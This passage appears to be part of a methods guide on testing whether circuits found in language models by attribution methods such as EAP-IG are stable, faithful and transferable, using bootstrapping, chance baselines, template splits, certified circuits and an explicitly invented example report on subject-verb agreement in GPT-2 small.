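The scope includes the model, the sentence frames and any filter on the prompts. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for circuits that make a model favor an animate noun after "The bridge was inspected by the" and an inanimate one after "The bridge was flooded by the". They kept only the pairs for which a model favored the right kind of noun in both sentences. For GPT-2 small, this left 4,721 of 9,532 pairs. Such a filter is reasonable, but the resulting circuit explains only the cases the model gets right.

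The researcher should also set aside the held-out prompts now. These prompts should use different nouns or names from the discovery prompts. Otherwise, a circuit that works only for particular words could pass.

This step fails if the model often gives the wrong answer, or if the output measure hardly changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. The researcher can then narrow the claim to sentences the model handles well, or choose another model.

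### Step 2: Fix the settings

The researcher fixes the corruption, the output measure, the formula, the number of integration steps and the circuit size before looking at any ranking. Circuit size needs particular care because researchers often choose it based on the results it gives. For example, Punzo and colleagues took the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness, which had 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in the other three models.

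A rule like this can give a different circuit size for each sample of prompts, so a bootstrap that keeps the size fixed would understate the variation. One solution is to choose the size on a separate set of pilot prompts and then keep it fixed. The other is to reapply the rule in every resample, which takes more compute because each resample needs its own faithfulness tests.

Doubling the number of integration steps should change no more than a few edges of the circuit. If it changes many, the researcher adds steps until the edge ranking is stable. If a second reasonable corruption leads to a different circuit, the researcher has to state which contrast the claim is about.

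### Step 3: Spot-check the scores against patching

Suppose the planned circuit has 300 edges. The researcher patches those 300, the 50 edges just below the cut-off, and 64 edges drawn at random from the rest. Patching each of these 414 edges on 50 prompt pairs takes 20,700 forward passes, fewer than patching every edge in GPT-2 small on a single pair.

The scores fail if many of the 300 edges have exact effects well below the cut-off or of the opposite sign, or if any of the 64 random edges has an effect large enough to belong in the circuit. "Many" has no established limit, but more than a tenth would be a reason to stop. After a failure, the researcher identifies which types of component cause the errors, where the reliability score can help, then chooses a formula that handles them better and repeats the check on different prompts. If no formula passes, the claim should cover only components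 that the researcher can patch exactly, such as attention heads.

### Step 4: Keep one row of scores per prompt

If the researcher saves each prompt's edge scores before averaging them, every later resample needs only new averages and no new forward or backward pass. The saved scores form a table $S$ with one row per prompt and one column per edge. If resample $b$ contains prompt $i$ a total of $w_i^{(b)}$ times, the new average for edge $e$ is

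$$\bar s_e^{(b)}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^{(b)}S_{ie}.$$

Here is an invented example with four prompts and two edges (shown as rows to save space):

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Original average | Average in resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge P | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Edge Q | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Times drawn | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | | |

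The resample puts Q above P, although the original sample had them the other way round.

For 1,000 prompts and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the table takes about 130 MB at four bytes per score. A thousand resamples require about 32 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B, has about 1.6 million edges counted the same way, so its table takes about 6.4 GB.

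In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) timed this shortcut on the image classifier ResNet-101. Finding one circuit took 1.0 seconds. Finding circuits for 1,000 subsamples took 1,007 seconds when they ran the whole method each time, but 2.4 seconds when they reused the saved scores.

The shortcut only works if the software can calculate the output measure separately for each prompt. It doesn't work for ACDC or learned masks, which have to run again on each resample.

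Averaging all the rows should reproduce the original ranking. If it does not, the software has probably taken absolute values or rescaled the scores at the wrong stage. The researcher should also remove the ten prompts with the largest scores and select the circuit again. If many edges change, a few prompts dominate the average, and the researcher should inspect them before continuing.

### Step 5: Bootstrap the circuit

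For each resample, the researcher draws as many rows with replacement as there are prompts, averages them, and selects a circuit using the rule fixed in advance. The researcher then computes the mean Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits and each edge's selection frequency, which is the share of circuits that contain it.

Prompts that share words may have similar scores, which makes the bootstrap overstate stability. If 1,000 prompts use only 25 different subjects, for example, it is safer to resample subjects, drawing each with all its prompts.

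**Chance overlap.** A Jaccard index means little without knowing what random circuits would give. If two circuits each contain $k$ edges drawn at random from $N$, an edge in one has a probability of $k/N$ of being in the other, so they share $k^2/N$ edges on average. The index is then about

$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{k^2/N}{2k-k^2/N}=\frac{k}{2N-k}.$$

For 300 of GPT-2 small's edges, this is about 0.005.

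This baseline is too low if the circuits favour one type of component, as Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for Gemma 2 2B favoured MLP blocks. Two random sets of 22 of the model's 234 components would have an index of about 0.05. But the model has only 26 MLP blocks, so two random sets of 22 *MLP blocks* share $22^2/26\approx18.6$ blocks on average, which gives

$$J\approx\frac{18.6}{44-18.6}\approx0.73.$$

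Any two sets of 22 MLP blocks chosen from 26 share at least 18, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.69. An index of 0.8 for such circuits is therefore barely above chance. It shows that the method tends to select MLP blocks, but it is weak evidence that the method identifies the ones that matter.

For a circuit with several types of member, the expected number of shared members is the sum of $k_t^2/N_t$ over the types, where $k_t$ is the number of members of type $t$ in the circuit and $N_t$ is the number in the model. Edges also have types, based on the component they feed into. If two random circuits in GPT-2 small each have 150 edges into attention heads, 100 into MLP blocks and 50 into the output, they share about 26.5 edges on average. Their index is then about 0.05, ten times the simple estimate.

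Bootstrap circuits also overlap partly because all resamples come from the same prompts. Even if every edge's score were pure noise of the same strength, two bootstrap circuits of 300 edges would have an index of about 0.05. Comparing circuits from two separate halves of the data avoids this, but each half has fewer prompts and so gives a noisier circuit.

**The 0.8 guideline.** Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a mean index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable. They call this tentative, with good reason. When $r$ of a circuit's $k$ edges are replaced, the index is $(k-r)/(k+r)$, which is at least 0.8 only if no more than a ninth of the edges are replaced. A circuit of 300 edges can have 33 replaced and stay above 0.8, but a circuit of eight falls below it if even one is replaced.

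Of the eight combinations of model and task in Méloux and colleagues' own bootstrap results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passed, and its circuit usually has one edge. The index tends to rise with the number of prompts, whereas more resamples only make the estimate more precise.

A circuit that falls below 0.8 can still be worth reporting, and the researcher can usually decide what to do from the selection frequencies. If most edges recur and only a few near the cut-off move in and out of the circuit, the researcher can add prompts or name only the edges with high frequencies. If the index has several peaks, the method may be switching between circuits, and comparing templates may explain why. If the index is close to its type-matched chance level, the researcher should not publish a list of edges. A claim about what the circuit does may still hold, because different sets of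 edges can work equally well.

### Step 6: Split the scores by template

The researcher can also find a circuit for each template by averaging only that template's rows in the table of scores. The researcher then compares the overlap between circuits from different templates with the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same template's prompts, using the same number of prompts each time.

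To test whether the difference between two templates' circuits could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the template labels among the rows, find the two circuits again, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an overlap as low as the original overlap, the circuits probably depend on the template.

In that case the average circuit may combine two mechanisms, even if it was stable under the bootstrap. The researcher should keep the circuits separate until the transfer test shows whether they work differently.

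### Step 7: Repeat with a second formula and a second model

The second formula should be one that fails for different reasons than the first, as RelP and EAP-IG do. Requiring an overlap of 0.8 between formulas would be unrealistic, since Li and Subramani found an average overlap of only 0.23 between RelP and EAP-IG.

A better test compares only the edges that each formula selects frequently. If these sets overlap no more than type-matched random sets do, the membership claim fails. The researcher should then patch the edges that only one formula selects and keep those with large exact effects.

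Edge labels don't correspond between models, so the researcher has to repeat the procedure on a second model and compare patterns in the results, such as which templates share a circuit. If the patterns differ, the claim about the first model may still hold, but the researcher should limit it to that model.

### Step 8: Run the transfer test on held-out data

The researcher now runs each template's circuit on the held-out prompts of every template, and on an unrelated task. Random circuits of the same size and composition provide a baseline. Punzo and colleagues made a similar comparison, and at the size they selected, their circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher on faithfulness than random edges.

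Li and Subramani used a stricter baseline to test whether removing a circuit damages performance on the task. They drew random components from outside the circuit, matching the number of each type in the circuit. This is impossible if the circuit contains more than half of the components of any type. For example, a circuit with 22 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLP blocks leaves only four for a baseline that needs 22. Using a smaller circuit solves this problem.

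If faithfulness is much lower on the held-out prompts than on the discovery prompts, the circuit depends on the particular words in the sample, and discovery needs more varied data. If random circuits do as well, the test can't support any claim about the circuit. If the circuit works on only some templates, the claim should cover only those templates.

Punzo and colleagues had to limit their claim in this way. On sentences from another dataset, GPT-2 small's circuit preferred the right kind of noun 95% of the time. When they also replaced the answer words with names, the circuit's accuracy fell to 5%, although the full model's accuracy was still 86%. They report the same faithfulness in both tests for each of their four models, so accuracy is the safer guide. They concluded that they had found a robust circuit for the behaviour they tested, but not *the* circuit for animacy.

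### Ways to build a steadier circuit

If the bootstrap shows that a circuit is unstable, the researcher can take stability into account when selecting edges. In their entry to the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues used bootstrapping to identify edges with consistent scores. Méloux and colleagues cite this as a way to select more faithful edges.

A researcher with a table of scores can do something similar by removing every edge whose average changes sign between resamples, then selecting the top $k$ from the rest. This removes edges that are mostly noise but does little for edges near the cut-off. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for an edge's average includes zero only if the edge's coefficient of variation is above about 16, so an edge can have a reliable sign and still be selected in some resamples but not others.

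**Majority voting** keeps edges that appear in more than half of the runs. It can help when separate runs give very different results, as with ACDC. For averaged gradient scores, it should change little, because an edge just above the cut-off in the full sample is also above it in roughly half of the resamples. Requiring edges to appear in 90% of the runs gives a smaller circuit with more dependable edges, but that circuit may not work. If two edges can replace each other and each appears in half of the runs, the 90% threshold removes both. The researcher therefore has to test the new circuit's faithfulness.

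**Bagging** combines the results of many runs. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for an attribution graph, which shows how learned features affect one another on a single prompt. It prunes the graph several times, using a different pair of node and edge thresholds each time, and sorts the edges by how often they survive. Edges that survive every time form the core, those that survive at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest count as noise.

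Comparing graphs across settings tests stability only if the graphs are not nested. If each graph contains the next smaller one, the edges common to all are just the smallest graph. Parekh avoids this by combining a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges, and vice versa. The same problem arises with EAP when the top 100, 300 and 1,000 edges come from one ranking, because their common edges are always the top 100, however unreliable the ranking is.

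In tests on 20 prompts, copying the core features from another prompt moved the output towards that prompt's answer almost three times as far as copying random features did, so the core seems to matter causally. But the method varies only the thresholds, so an edge can survive every setting on one prompt and be absent on the next. Parekh also notes that the frequencies give no formal limit on the number of false edges.

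**Certified Circuits** provides a guarantee. Anani and colleagues delete each prompt with probability $p$, find a circuit from the remaining prompts and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with a statistical allowance for the limited number of runs. An edge missing from more than a share $\tau$ is certified as outside the circuit. The method makes no decision about the other edges and leaves them out.

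The guarantee covers any change of up to $r$ prompts, whether someone adds, removes or replaces them. A run deletes all $r$ of these prompts with probability $p^r$, and its result is then the same with or without the change. The change can therefore lower an edge's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. An edge that starts above $\tau$ keeps a majority as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$, which gives

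$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

With $p=0.99$ and $\tau=0.9$, $r$ is 50, which is large for a dataset of only 100 prompts. Anani and colleagues state that the certified decision itself can't change, but their proof shows only that an edge keeps its majority. Fifty changes could lower an edge's share from just above 0.90 to just above 0.50, which is below the threshold, so running the method again might leave the edge out.

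Deleting each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99 leaves an average of one prompt per run, and about 37% of runs have none. The result depends on how the software handles an empty dataset. If it returned no edges, no edge could appear in more than about 63% of runs, and the method could certify none at $\tau=0.9$. Most of the runs that do have prompts have exactly one, so to be certified, an edge has to rank high on nearly every individual prompt, which is much stricter than ranking high on average.

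On held-out prompts of the same kind, certified circuits in GPT-2 small matched EAP-IG's 100% accuracy with fewer edges, using 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30% for IOI and 1% instead of 4% for greater-than. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ and reported the best for each test, which probably overstates the method's performance somewhat. On image classifiers, certified circuits were also more accurate than majority voting. But the guarantee does not cover errors in the gradient formula or a rewording of the whole dataset.

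For most projects, bootstrap selection frequencies are enough, and the researcher can calculate them from existing scores. Certification is more useful when someone else may later add to or edit the dataset.

### An example of a complete report

The following results are invented. A researcher wants to know how GPT-2 small chooses between "is" and "are" when other words separate the subject from the verb.

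| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Templates | A: "The keys on the cabinet"; B: "The keys that the man found" |
| Prompts | 1,000 pairs for discovery and 400 held out, half from each template, with no nouns in common |
| Corruption | The subject changes from plural to singular or the reverse |
| Output measure | Logit of the right verb minus logit of the wrong one; average 2.9 on clean prompts and −2.8 on corrupted ones |
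| Model's accuracy | 94% on held-out prompts |
| Formula | EAP-IG over inputs with 40 steps; doubling the steps changes two edges |
| Circuit | The 300 edges with the highest absolute average scores, a size chosen on 100 pilot pairs |
| Activation patching | 281 of the 300 edges have exact effects of the right sign and above the cut-off; none of 64 random edges from the rest does |
| Bootstrap | Mean Jaccard index 0.74 over 1,000 resamples, with one peak; type-matched chance 0.05; 214 edges appear in at least 90% of circuits |
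| Template split | Mean Jaccard index 0.61 between templates and 0.65 within them, with 250 prompts per circuit |
| Second formula | RelP's circuit shares 165 of the 300 edges; 141 edges appear in at least 90% of resamples under both formulas |
| Faithfulness on held-out prompts | 0.86 for the circuit, 0.71 for the 141 edges alone, 0.02 for type-matched random circuits |
| Second model | Pythia-160M's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.81 and also works on both templates |
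| Unrelated task | Removing the circuit lowers accuracy on IOI from 99% to 58% |

For the transfer test, the researcher adds a third template, C, which ends with the subject ("Yesterday the keys"). The table shows faithfulness on held-out prompts.

| Circuit found on | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Template B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Template C | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

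The circuits for A and B are only 0.03 better on their own template than on each other's, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.07. Transfer to and from C fails in both directions. The bootstrap result is below 0.8, so the researcher can't present all 300 edges as reliable members of the circuit. These results permit the following conclusion:

> We tested two kinds of sentence in which other words separate the subject from the verb. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 300 edges reproduces about 86% of the subject's effect on the choice between "is" and "are" in these sentences, and we found no clear difference between the circuits for the two kinds. Two resamples of the prompts typically disagree on about 15% of the edges, so we name only the 141 edges that recur under both formulas, which reproduce 71% of the effect. The circuit does not explain sentences in which the subject comes directly before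 the verb, and some of its edges are also necessary for an unrelated task.
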